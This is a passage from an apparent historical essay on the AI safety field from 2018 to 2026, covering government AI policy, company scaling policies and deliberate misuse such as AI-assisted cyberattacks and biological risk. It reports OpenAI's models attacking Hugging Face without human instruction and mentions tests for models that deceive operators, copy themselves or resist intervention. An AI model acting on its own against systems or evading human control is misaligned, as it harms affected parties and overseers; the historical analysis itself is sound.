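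No one is on record arguing that the field should leave compute alone because its effort would do more good elsewhere, so the present evidence doesn't support blaming leverage reasoning for this delay. Such reasoning would more naturally have supported work on compute. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had advised against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy, and by 2021 Heim was describing a subject with few researchers and unusual agreement about their goals.

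## Governments as actors in AI development, 2018 to 2026

The export controls of 2022 showed that a government would restrict AI hardware for its own reasons. It was less clear whether any government would respond to the dangers that worried the AI safety field. Before 2023, many in the field expected governments to ignore those dangers or respond unhelpfully.

### Pessimism before ChatGPT

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) surveyed work on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. It remarked that one could say "public policy on AGI does not exist", because governments seldom treated AGI separately from AI as a whole. Regulation was also controversial among researchers.

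Some people who worked in policy were also pessimistic. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had earlier run OpenAI's policy team, wrote in *Spicy takes about AI policy (Clark, 2022)* that governments were "so unfathomably behind the frontier" that they had no notion of how to regulate AI, and he was not sure they could. He added that most of the AI policy people he spoke to seemed uninterested in how the technology worked.

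Yudkowsky was even more pessimistic. According to a comment on *Our current big stupid*, a post that criticized the field for neglecting policy, he still thought in early 2023 that anyone who worked on AI policy was hopelessly naive. He wanted them to first try banning gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, to learn how hard policy is.

There were more specific reasons for doubt. A law against building AGI would need a definition of AGI research that companies could not easily get around. Some governments would want to build AGI before their rivals did. An arms-control treaty for software would be hard to verify without very intrusive inspections.

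Other people doubted that the field had anything useful to ask for. One commenter said they had been pessimistic about policy from about 2018 to 2021 because they knew of no policies that seemed likely to help. They also disliked watching effective altruists seek positions of power without a clear idea of what to do there. By late 2023 they still thought this objection was sound, but they regretted trusting Yudkowsky's rhetoric about how the world works without a clearly stated model to support it. Some people worried that political work would tempt people to exaggerate or lie.

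Demaree disagreed with the pessimists. He argued that if Yudkowsky was right that alignment would fail, the solution was to make sure nobody built AGI, and that this was more realistic than it sounded. He thought ideas from the forum LessWrong could spread through a chain of readers. The bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander read the forum, the economist Tyler Cowen read the bloggers, and the bestselling author Malcolm Gladwell read Cowen. Demaree admitted that most people did not share Yudkowsky's fears but thought this could change fast.

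Yudkowsky later began to argue publicly for regulation. A reader of *Our current big stupid* tried to explain the change with guessed probabilities. If Yudkowsky had once put humanity's chance of survival at 50% if people worked on alignment and 1% if they pursued a ban instead, alignment would clearly have been the better choice. If he later changed those figures to 1% for alignment and 5% for a ban, a ban would have become the better choice, although it would still probably fail.

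Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had despaired of alignment well before 2023 and by then probably put its chances closer to 2%. If so, his preference for alignment over a ban rested on the difference between 2% and 1%, and a slightly better opinion of governments would have reversed it. Both readers were guessing, so this is not evidence that Yudkowsky made such a calculation.

### People already working on policy

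Some people had never accepted this pessimism. Jason Matheny helped lead the task force that wrote a national AI research plan for the US government in 2016. He then founded CSET and later became head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization that advises the US government.

Governments were also becoming more active. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) found that AI researchers and their allies had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies. Experts from this community had helped write the European Union's ethics guidelines for AI, and Commissioner Margrethe Vestager had strongly indicated that future EU law would build on their work. The European Commission proposed that law, the AI Act, in April 2021.

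China was also moving toward regulation. A 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards called for regulating systems that might threaten human life, and another in 2019 raised the possibility of algorithms improving themselves. China published draft rules on deepfakes in January 2022, and its rules on recommendation algorithms took effect that March.

By 2021, it was unreasonable to expect governments to leave AI alone, but there was still good reason to doubt that they would take the risk of human extinction seriously, because most of these documents dealt with discrimination, privacy, product safety or control of information.

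Many people who worked on policy also kept quiet about extinction. In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue from November 2023, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that for about five years they had usually been the most vocal in urging others not to discuss the subject in public. They feared that it would "make us look like clowns" and spoil their chances with officials.

The other participant, OliviaJ, worked on AI policy in Washington and was more sympathetic. She had heard secondhand that a congressional office took someone less seriously after they mentioned existential risk. An AI takeover also takes a long time to explain, so she was often tempted to mention it briefly and talk about terrorists or foreign adversaries instead. But she worried that people who adopt the usual official tone about balancing innovation and safety don't sound like they think "we all might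 die".

Habryka and OliviaJ disagreed about whether staying silent had done any harm. Habryka guessed that people could have spoken out at least a year earlier, and perhaps in 2015, when Bill Gates, Elon Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis were already paying attention. OliviaJ doubted that anyone could have done so before ChatGPT without the backlash people feared. Habryka acknowledged that she might be right. The evidence from conversations is also mixed. A researcher who left MIRI in about 2017 had been telling colleagues ever since that Uber drivers and academics in other fields easily understood the case for worrying about AI.

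### What changed in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and by early 2023 it had 100 million monthly users. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later, in *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt.

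In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known deep learning researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The British government's position changed especially fast. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes a March 2023 white paper that put growth ahead of emerging risks. The white paper proposed regulating uses of AI rather than the technology itself, though it accepted that systems like ChatGPT might change the balance. By June the government had put a £100 million task force under Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI".

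On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that included reporting rules for the largest models. Two days later, Britain opened a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. China, the United States, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration that acknowledged AI's potential for catastrophic harm. Britain turned its AI task force into an AI Safety Institute, which planned to test whether models could deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist human intervention. The United States announced its own institute.

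*AI Safety* (2024), a skeptical overview, attributed the new enthusiasm to governments and corporations, with only limited involvement by academics. It noted that discussion of the EU's AI Act had started earlier and that the act had a different tone, because it sorts uses of AI by level of risk. Governments were already interested in regulating AI when they became interested in catastrophic risk in 2023.

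### Barnett's argument

In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, published on November 1, 2023, Barnett argued that people had often assumed society would ignore the dangers of AI until it was too late. He thought dangerous abilities were unlikely to appear without warning, so people would have time to study them and pass laws. For example, people already worried about AI systems that deceive their users, and he expected them to keep worrying as the systems improved.

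He concluded that substantial regulation would probably come whether or not the field campaigned for it, so the field should spend less effort on general calls for action and more on making the rules thoughtful and well targeted. He thought it should also look for problems that governments would not solve by default. One candidate was value drift, a gradual change in the values that guide society.

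Barnett thought the field had underestimated how much other people would do about regulation and had not revised that estimate as AI improved.

Barnett shared some of the field's libertarian leanings, but they made him expect more regulation. He thought governments would regulate any frightening new technology by default, though not always sensibly. He also expected them to become stricter or more lenient as they learned how hard AI was to control. His concern was whether they would have the means to adjust.

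Several people who replied agreed that the field had a blind spot. One, posting as JWS, pointed out that two influential models of AI progress, including Davidson's model of takeoff speed, left out politics.

Another reader, SammyDMartin, had warned in 2020 that people underestimate how strongly societies respond to crises. He thought the pessimists had misread the years before ChatGPT. They considered the danger obvious and saw governments do nothing, so they concluded that governments were incapable. He considered it at least as likely that officials had not yet seen the danger. He judged that events in 2023 had gone slightly better than he expected, and better than 98% of the outcomes some people had imagined.

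### Whether governments would matter

JWS also suggested that people neglected policy work because they expected AI to go from harmless to unstoppable without warning, in which case "what governments do doesn't matter". JWS thought this assumption was not holding up well. ChatGPT was a warning of sorts, and politicians noticed it. But it showed only that AI could alarm people at an early stage, and a sudden jump in capabilities later could still leave governments too little time to respond.

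This was a weak reason to ignore governments even in 2014, when Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that strategy can affect the speed of takeoff.

Another objection to Barnett was that much of the 2023 response followed years of work by people in the AI safety field rather than happening by default, so the lesson might be to do more of that work. One reader credited the field with giving respectable scientists such as Hinton and Bengio arguments they could read and endorse. A second cited a think tank ranking that placed two of the field's organizations above Chatham House, a leading British institute, for work on AI, but said he had not looked closely at how the ranking worked.

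China and the EU offer rough evidence that governments would probably have regulated AI in some way even without the AI safety field's influence. Worries about AI takeover had much less influence in China, yet China regulated deepfakes and recommendation algorithms and, in 2023, required developers of generative AI to check their training data and test their models. The EU proposed its AI Act before concern about extinction was widespread. Without the field's influence, however, the content of regulation might have been different. Biden's executive order might have looked more like his administration's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was about discrimination and privacy.

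Barnett agreed that the field should not become complacent. He argued for moving people to the problems least likely to be solved by default, which is compatible with their earlier work having been needed.

### Whether weak rules would help

Other critics doubted that the regulation would be strong enough. One noted that nobody at Bletchley had seriously considered a moratorium. Another worried that governments would delay action, weaken it or direct it at lesser risks, then move on to the next crisis. He suggested collecting past cases to see how often political talk leads to action. Barnett accepted that AI might be so hard to control that no normal amount of regulation would be enough, but he saw no strong evidence for this.

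Weak safety rules might do harm. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) describes a mathematical model with a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI, and specialists who adapt it for particular uses. The regulator sets a minimum safety standard for the company, the specialists or both. The company then decides how safe and how capable to make the AI.

In this model, a weak standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than no standard at all. This can happen if the company does less safety work because it knows the specialists must make up the difference. Stricter standards for both can improve safety and performance, since each can rely on the other to do its part. The result comes from a simplified model rather than observation, but it gives reason for caution about policies like Britain's of March 2023, which targeted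 uses of AI instead of the technology.

When AI safety advocates persuade governments that superintelligent AI is dangerous, they also convey that it is powerful, and officials may decide that their country must build it first. *The failed strategy of artificial intelligence doomers* argues that the field made this mistake once before, when its warnings helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories.

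### Why the field was unprepared

In mid-2023, a LessWrong user called Ras1513 asked why the AI safety field, after worrying about AI for some 20 years, had not prepared for the public's attention with plain explanations, media training, political contacts and answers to common objections. Ras1513 did not assume that anyone would have listened sooner.

Several readers recalled that AI safety gave public policy little attention partly because people used to expect a "brain in a box in a basement." Ras1513 had not known this and accepted that public policy made little sense if the main actor was someone in a basement. Another reader thought it was less clear that most people still expected a sudden takeoff in the last few years before ChatGPT, and doubted that this expectation was the central reason.

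A shortage of people may have mattered more. A former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute recalled a discussion in about 2019 of the growing hostility between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. He expected the quarrel to get worse once AI became a mainstream issue and had specific ideas for easing it, such as attending each other's conferences, but nobody had time to carry them out. A project on how to communicate about extinction got about a fifth of one junior person's time.

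He still thought most of his colleagues had made the right choices. Toby Ord, for example, was writing *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk that later reached people at the United Nations.

Another factor was that people at MIRI and LessWrong had resisted campaigns aimed at a mass audience, partly because they feared that a large movement would be unable to reason carefully. Many LessWrong users disliked a 2022 contest for short, persuasive statements about AI risk because they found it too political.

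Some people had prepared for a surge of interest. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, expected one partly because he thought language models would soon score well enough on a standard knowledge test for Google to see them as a threat to its search engine. Wealthy, well-connected people at a party had also seemed increasingly anxious about AI. During 2022 he cut back his technical research to work on outreach, and he held one finished paper for months so he could release it after GPT-4. A team of volunteers had spent two and a half years building a website that answered common questions about AI safety.

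LessWrong users seldom heard about some of the people working on AI policy in Washington. One person who had worked there for about 18 months knew 10 to 20 people in AI policy well and had met perhaps 100 others, most of whom had started before 2022. They typically put the risk of extinction between 0.5% and 10%, while many LessWrong users put it above 30%. Because their estimates were lower, they gave more weight to policies that would do good even if AI never threatened humanity's survival.

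Some readers thought the question was unfair. One said there were "so many possible worlds we might have incorrectly prepared for", and Ras1513 agreed that hindsight made the answer look obvious. Another rejected the premise because extinction from AI had become a respectable concern within months and Britain was spending millions on safety.

Criticizing the field for not predicting ChatGPT relies more on hindsight than criticizing it for having nothing ready. One AI safety researcher had expected the subject to become mainstream eventually, but had assumed that the field could increase its demands gradually as more people were convinced. After the sudden change of 2023, he wished the field had prepared some "huge asks" in advance. A few draft laws would have taken little effort to write and would have been useful whenever attention came.

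*Our current big stupid* warned that the field was about to repeat the mistake. It described a scenario in which 40% of people believed that AI could take over, perhaps because another 1% of the population was losing its jobs every month, and said that hardly anyone on LessWrong was planning for it. By 2025, the claim about planning was an exaggeration. According to a reply to *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, 34% of the forum's AI posts were clearly relevant to governance and another 12% might be. But those posts did not necessarily contain plans that governments could use.

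### The plan of 2024

By 2024 many people in the field had a plan that depended on voluntary promises by companies. The first step was to buy time by having companies publish policies, often called responsible scaling policies, that committed them to test their models for dangerous abilities and to stop if their safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt similar policies.

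The second step was to build AI that could speed up safety research, perhaps two or three times, and to develop ways to control it. The third was to use that AI to solve the remaining technical and political problems. People had thought least about this step, and some hoped to improvise. The plan also assumed that nobody could halt AI development soon, but that governments and companies might accept a pause once the danger was clear.

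Not everyone had agreed to the plan. One reader described it as the plan of Constellation, a shared office in Berkeley used by several safety organizations, and said that others had worked to keep different plans viable.

California tried to turn AI developers' safety promises into law. Its bill SB 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than $10^{26}$ operations to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, follow it and be able to shut their models down. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. He argued that regulating only the largest models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

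A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety policies, follow them and report serious incidents, but lets the companies decide how strict the policies are.

U.S. federal policy changed much more abruptly. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Britain and the United States kept their AI safety institutes but removed "safety" from the names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

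In April 2026 a researcher who had helped propose the scaling policies concluded that many of the plan's policy parts had failed. Most companies had written weaker policies than Anthropic's, and many of these did not mention withdrawing a model from use. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had plausibly already broken its policy, and Anthropic had made its own substantially less strict. The researcher thought the 2024 election had put AI governance on "hard mode", because the new administration opposed much of what the field had counted as progress and had antagonized allies whose cooperation it would need.

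The researcher admitted they had been naive, but did not think the field had lost. Ordinary safety techniques were working somewhat better than expected, governments outside the United States seemed more likely to have influence, and the American public was very suspicious of AI.

Relying on a friendly administration may have been reasonable in 2024, because the presidential election was close, but the plan had little to fall back on if the election went the other way. It was also foreseeable that voluntary promises would be weak, because a company that writes its own rules can change them when a competitor gets ahead. California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 before the election, so the change of president does not explain the veto.

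The pessimists of 2021 had expected too little of governments. The planners of 2024 thought the attention AI had won would achieve more than it did. One AI researcher later imagined telling an audience in 2003 that machines would one day pass the Turing test, answer doctoral exam questions and find unknown flaws in software. The researcher thought everyone there would have agreed that drastic policies would be acceptable by then, but people got used to each new ability within days.

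### Dependence on the companies

The plan also needed people who could criticize the companies when they broke their promises, but many of the field's researchers worked for those companies. The retrospective estimated that by 2026 most of the field's skilled labor was at Anthropic. Some readers thought this estimate was too high, especially for policy and public opinion work, where independent groups remained important.

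Ngo, who had worked at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, argued in 2026 that AI companies had captured the field. He wrote that fear of antagonizing OpenAI's executives had governed many of his actions there. He made the charge when Christiano joined OpenAI's board, and resigned his membership of Constellation in protest. Ngo still called Christiano a brilliant researcher and a prescient forecaster, but thought that joining the board would make it harder for Christiano to speak openly about the company's failures. Ngo's account of his own conduct is stronger evidence than his judgment of other people's motives, and it describes a problem that voluntary commitments could not fix.

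*Best practices already exist* argues that AI safety needs more political will, not more research into good safety practices. It blames "learned helplessness around politics" for keeping researchers in more comfortable work, and suggests that advocacy takes less skill than they assume.

### Governments in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without instructions from any person. On November 16, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The state was asking a court to judge the company's precautions after they had failed, two years after the veto of SB 1047.

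The United States and China also began to talk about AI, although their rivalry had been a common reason to think international rules were impossible. Axios reported that, after a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

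## Deliberate misuse of AI, 2018 to 2026

Within weeks of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had ordered, people were using AI to break into computers on a much larger scale. AI safety researchers had helped forecast such attacks eight years earlier, but the field then did little work on misuse for about five years.

### The forecast of 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) presented the conclusions of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford for specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, drones, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism. The paper came largely from within the AI safety field, as 15 of its 26 authors worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, OpenAI or Open Philanthropy. It said that AI safety research focused on unintended harm and that malicious use had received less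 attention.

The forecast began with the work an attack requires. A criminal who sends the same fake email to a million people will fool very few of them. A message that imitates a friend of the victim works much better, but someone has to research each victim, so attackers had to choose between many crude attacks and a few good ones. AI that did the research would remove much of this trade-off. More people could carry out attacks, existing attackers could strike more often, and less valuable targets would become worth attacking. Brundage and colleagues also expected the tools to spread quickly, because other people often reproduced new AI algorithms within days or weeks.

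In one of their invented scenarios, which now looks familiar, large companies and parts of some Western governments use AI to find flaws in their own software, which makes them safer. After a year or two, criminals adopt the same methods and demand €300 each from tens of millions of people. Fully updated computers mostly resist the attack, but older phones, laptops and household devices don't.

The report considered only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, by 2023. It correctly forecast automated hacking, but this window made the forecast somewhat early. It also predicted that AI-assisted attacks would be finely targeted and hard to trace. It covered digital, physical and political security, and did not treat biology as a separate area.

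### Why misuse stayed a minor subject

Kirchner and colleagues sorted AI safety articles published up to 2022 into five clusters based on their wording. None of the clusters was about misuse, though some articles on misuse may have been placed in the governance cluster.

Researchers passed over misuse even though they did not think it improbable. In the 2020 survey on existential catastrophes, the typical respondent thought misuse was about as likely to be the cause as any single scenario in which AI itself goes wrong.

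Misuse was neglected partly because of how people defined AI safety. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that Christiano co-wrote, was about accidents and listed "abuse" among related problems that researchers in machine learning and other fields had begun to think about. Its lead author, Dario Amodei, also co-wrote the 2018 report, so he knew about the danger but treated it as a separate topic.

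Other people doubted that misuse could threaten humanity's survival. In 2024 AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, listed ten arguments that AI poses an existential risk. Only two were mainly about what people might do with the power AI gives them. One was that AI could speed up the development of other dangerous technologies and give more people access to them. AI Impacts recorded the objections that people might never use such a technology and that one bad enough to cause extinction might not be feasible soon. A reader thought the second objection was very easy to dismiss, since programs that predict protein structure already existed.

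Police forces, intelligence agencies and security companies also already worked against hackers and terrorists, while almost nobody outside AI safety worked on AI that pursues unintended aims. Effective altruists treated engineered pandemics as a separate cause, with its own funding and specialists. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI. Someone who worried about AI-designed viruses could reasonably leave them to the people working on pandemics.

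Written statements of this argument from before 2023 are hard to find. The 2016 paper comes closest, but it only noted that other people were working on abuse and did not give this as a reason for leaving the topic out. The argument may have influenced people who never wrote it down, or it may be an explanation made in hindsight.

### The turn in 2023

Misuse had been a marginal topic in AI safety, but in 2023 it became prominent in the field's public documents. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) listed malicious use first among four kinds of risk, and bioterrorism first within it. The paper argued that the chance of an engineered pandemic grows with the number of people who could create one, which it put at about 30,000, and that AI assistants could make that number many times larger. It also described a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered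 a drug-design program to search for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Within six hours the program had produced 40,000 candidates for chemical weapons.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) hardly mentioned cybercrime, the first kind of misuse to surge, in its account of malicious use. It discussed cyberwarfare separately, as a result of military competition. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) had covered hacking at length and had no section on biology, so the emphasis had almost reversed.

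The AI companies' safety policies followed the same pattern. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, required stronger safeguards for any model that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. OpenAI's December 2023 policy tracked three dangers that were mainly about misuse (cyberattacks, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) and a fourth, the model's autonomy. Google DeepMind's 2024 policy also included biological and cyber thresholds.

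Some people in the field thought this had gone too far. In 2024 one LessWrong user complained that advocates who wanted to sound normal tried to get everyone worried about AI-made bioweapons, even when they did not think these were the most plausible or worrying danger. The user thought this misled officials and led to poor policies, but saw signs of improvement. OliviaJ's admission that she was tempted to talk about terrorists instead of an AI takeover supports the complaint, because she was describing her own conduct.

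The complaint is stronger when applied to how people spoke to officials than to what they worked on. The companies also began with misuse because it was easier to test. An evaluator could ask a model difficult questions about viruses and compare its answers with an expert's, but nobody had an equally simple test for whether a model would turn against its developers. All three policies also covered some form of autonomy, and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* had a long section on AI that escapes human control. None of this shows that research on loss of control shrank.

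Another LessWrong user made the opposite complaint, that the field still paid too little attention to ordinary people's worries about impersonation, misinformation and tyrants who use AI to gain power.

### Cyberattacks in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a criminal had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand money from them. In November it described a spying campaign against about 30 targets by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

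A year later such attacks no longer required much skill. Security companies have long tested their clients' defenses by attacking them, and in 2026 developers released free programs that let AI agents do this. One of them, ARTEX, came out in July, and attackers were abusing it within weeks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026). The program disappeared from GitHub, a site for sharing code, on October 8. A search of internet records from June to late November found 8,427 exposed ARTEX control panels, about 90% of which first appeared after that date. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, but the number supports the 2018 warning that it would be hard to stop such tools from spreading.

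Officials were slow to see a rise in attacks. Martin (2026) wrote on September 22, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers were issuing record numbers of fixes but nobody had observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. In early November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin (2026) noted in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* that experts still had not seen attackers exploit many more flaws.

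Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said that AI agents work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn immediately from failure and cost little to run. Attackers combined the free hacking programs with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. But the weaknesses they exploited were not new, and the agents used tools that a typical attacker already had. The NCSC thought that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The agents were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, unlike the hard-to-trace attacks forecast in 2018, though later agents may be quieter.

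This comparison with human attackers may not hold for long. On December 1 the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test that Britain's AI Security Institute had built. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the test had no planted flaw, and the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability".

The FBI warned on December 5 that attackers had been using AI tools against government, law enforcement and other critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. The warning named no victims or culprits (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA, the federal agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks that used automated AI tools. The FBI called ARTEX an example of a wider shift to "largely automated cyberattacks"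 (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks.

In August, US agencies described an "active threat" to the Siemens controllers that run pumps and other machinery in the energy, water and farming industries. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers were using AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring software. The agencies described scouting and preparation but no successful sabotage.

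Japan has published the clearest numbers. Its privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports a month of data breaches through unauthorized access from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The September total was 303, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). The daily rate therefore rose from about 10 in September to about 52 in October. These figures exclude financial and telecommunications companies.

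It is unclear how much of this increase came from AI. Nippon.com reported only a belief that many of the breaches involved AI tools. One successful attack on a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports, so the 830 reports may represent far fewer attacks. But the rise coincided with the one in Britain, and other explanations would have to account for both.

### More known flaws and a steady share exploited

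Some statistics seem to show little change. The security company VulnCheck found that the share of software flaws attackers exploited had stayed at about 1.4%, even as the number of published flaws surged. By November 13 it had counted 100,222 published in 2026. Another count put the total for all of 2025 at 48,150, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). VulnCheck attributed most of the surge to people searching for flaws with AI.

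If attackers used a steady 1.4% of published flaws, the number they used would have roughly doubled, from about 670 of those published in 2025 to about 1,400 of those published so far in 2026. Other counts show slower growth. Security researchers at Cisco Talos found that published flaws rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws known to have been exploited rose 37%, according to *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026). Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025, which is a monthly rate about two-thirds higher, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026).

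These figures fit a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI has so far helped people find flaws more than exploit them (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Microsoft's October 2026 update covered 1,415 flaws, one of which attackers had already exploited. But each fix also gives attackers information. Google's researchers thought attackers might be using AI to compare the old and new versions of a program, work out what the fix repaired, and attack anyone who had not yet installed it.

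The statistics also exclude much of what the NCSC and the FBI described. ARTEX attacks often combine several small mistakes in how an organization has set up its systems, such as a forgotten password or an unprotected connection, to gain full control. Those mistakes are not flaws in published software, so they are not counted. The number of break-ins could therefore rise fivefold while the share of published flaws that attackers exploit stayed at 1.4%.

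### Whether the security profession filled the gap

The argument for leaving misuse to people outside AI safety is strongest in cybersecurity. The research company Gartner forecast that the world would spend $213 billion on information security in 2025, about 520 times what Coefficient Giving granted for AI safety that year. Most of this money paid for ordinary protection that organizations would have needed without AI. But if only 1% of it was relevant to AI-assisted attacks, that would still be about five times Coefficient's total.

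Familiar precautions would have stopped most of the attacks of 2026, but many organizations had not taken them. The head of the NCSC said the problem was weaknesses that organizations had tolerated "for far too long", and that AI had not "invented new ways to attack us". Another NCSC official thought AI would help attackers more than defenders, at least for a while, because automated defenses were not yet reliable.

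More AI safety researchers could not have made thousands of companies update their software, but they could have done more about the AI tools used for hacking. The 2018 report had recommended that AI researchers assess a system's risks before publishing it and consider giving access through a central provider that could cut off abusers. These were questions about AI development, on which security professionals had no special authority. By 2026, anyone could still download a capable model and a program for hacking with it. The field underweighted this part of the problem. Its decision to leave the rest of cybersecurity to others looks fairly sound in hindsight, even though the attacks happened.

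### Biological weapons

Biological misuse has received much more attention than hacking, and so far there is no public report of a biological attack carried out with AI's help.

Evidence on whether AI could help an attacker depends on what researchers measure. In January 2024, OpenAI published an experiment with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Half had only the internet, and half could also use GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 did slightly better on tasks related to making a biological threat, but the difference could have been due to chance. That same month, RAND compared attack plans written with and without a language model and found no significant difference in how workable they were.

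Later models helped more with written tasks. In a trial Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, people who used the model wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon that scored about 2.5 times as high as plans by people who had only the internet. Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio found in early 2026 that novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biological problems as novices without them. The novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of four sets of problems.

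Laboratory work is harder to learn from text. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory procedures like those needed to produce a virus. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Few people in either group completed the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. It also tested models that are now more than a year old.

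Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold requiring them, and OpenAI took the same precaution with its ChatGPT agent that July. The safeguards include programs that block questions and answers about dangerous biology, but they work only on the companies' own services. Someone who downloads an open model can remove its restrictions, so the safeguards may do little more than delay misuse until open models catch up.

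The absence of an attack is less reassuring than it seems. Suppose that 30,000 people have been able to create a dangerous pathogen for ten years, and that none has deliberately started a pandemic. That record is still consistent with each person having a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying each year. If AI raised the number of capable people to 3 million and the chance per person stayed the same, there could be anywhere from zero to 30 attempts a year.

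Biological misuse therefore can't yet count as a scenario that the field neglected and that later materialized. If anything, the field and the companies prepared for it early. Biosecurity specialists supplied much of the expertise, so the division of labor worked here, though AI researchers didn't make much use of that expertise until 2023.

### Fraud, propaganda and surveillance

The 2018 report suggested that a chatbot might eventually pose on a video call as someone the victim knew. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup paid criminals about $25 million after a video call in which all of his apparent colleagues were AI-generated fakes.

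The AI safety field did little to prevent frauds of this kind, but that was consistent with its aim of reducing catastrophic risk. Banks, social media companies, journalists and AI ethics researchers had strong reasons to work on fraud and propaganda and did so, with mixed success. The field's poor relations with AI ethics researchers probably hurt it more here than its choice of priorities did.

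Relying on governments to prevent misuse makes little sense when a government is using AI for surveillance and repression. Brundage and colleagues had warned that authoritarian states could use AI to analyze mass surveillance data and target propaganda. Hendrycks and colleagues later described how rulers might use it to make their power permanent. The security profession was least likely to solve these kinds of misuse, which strengthens the case that the AI safety field should have worked on them earlier, though nobody has measured how much of such repression depends on AI.

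### An attack that nobody ordered

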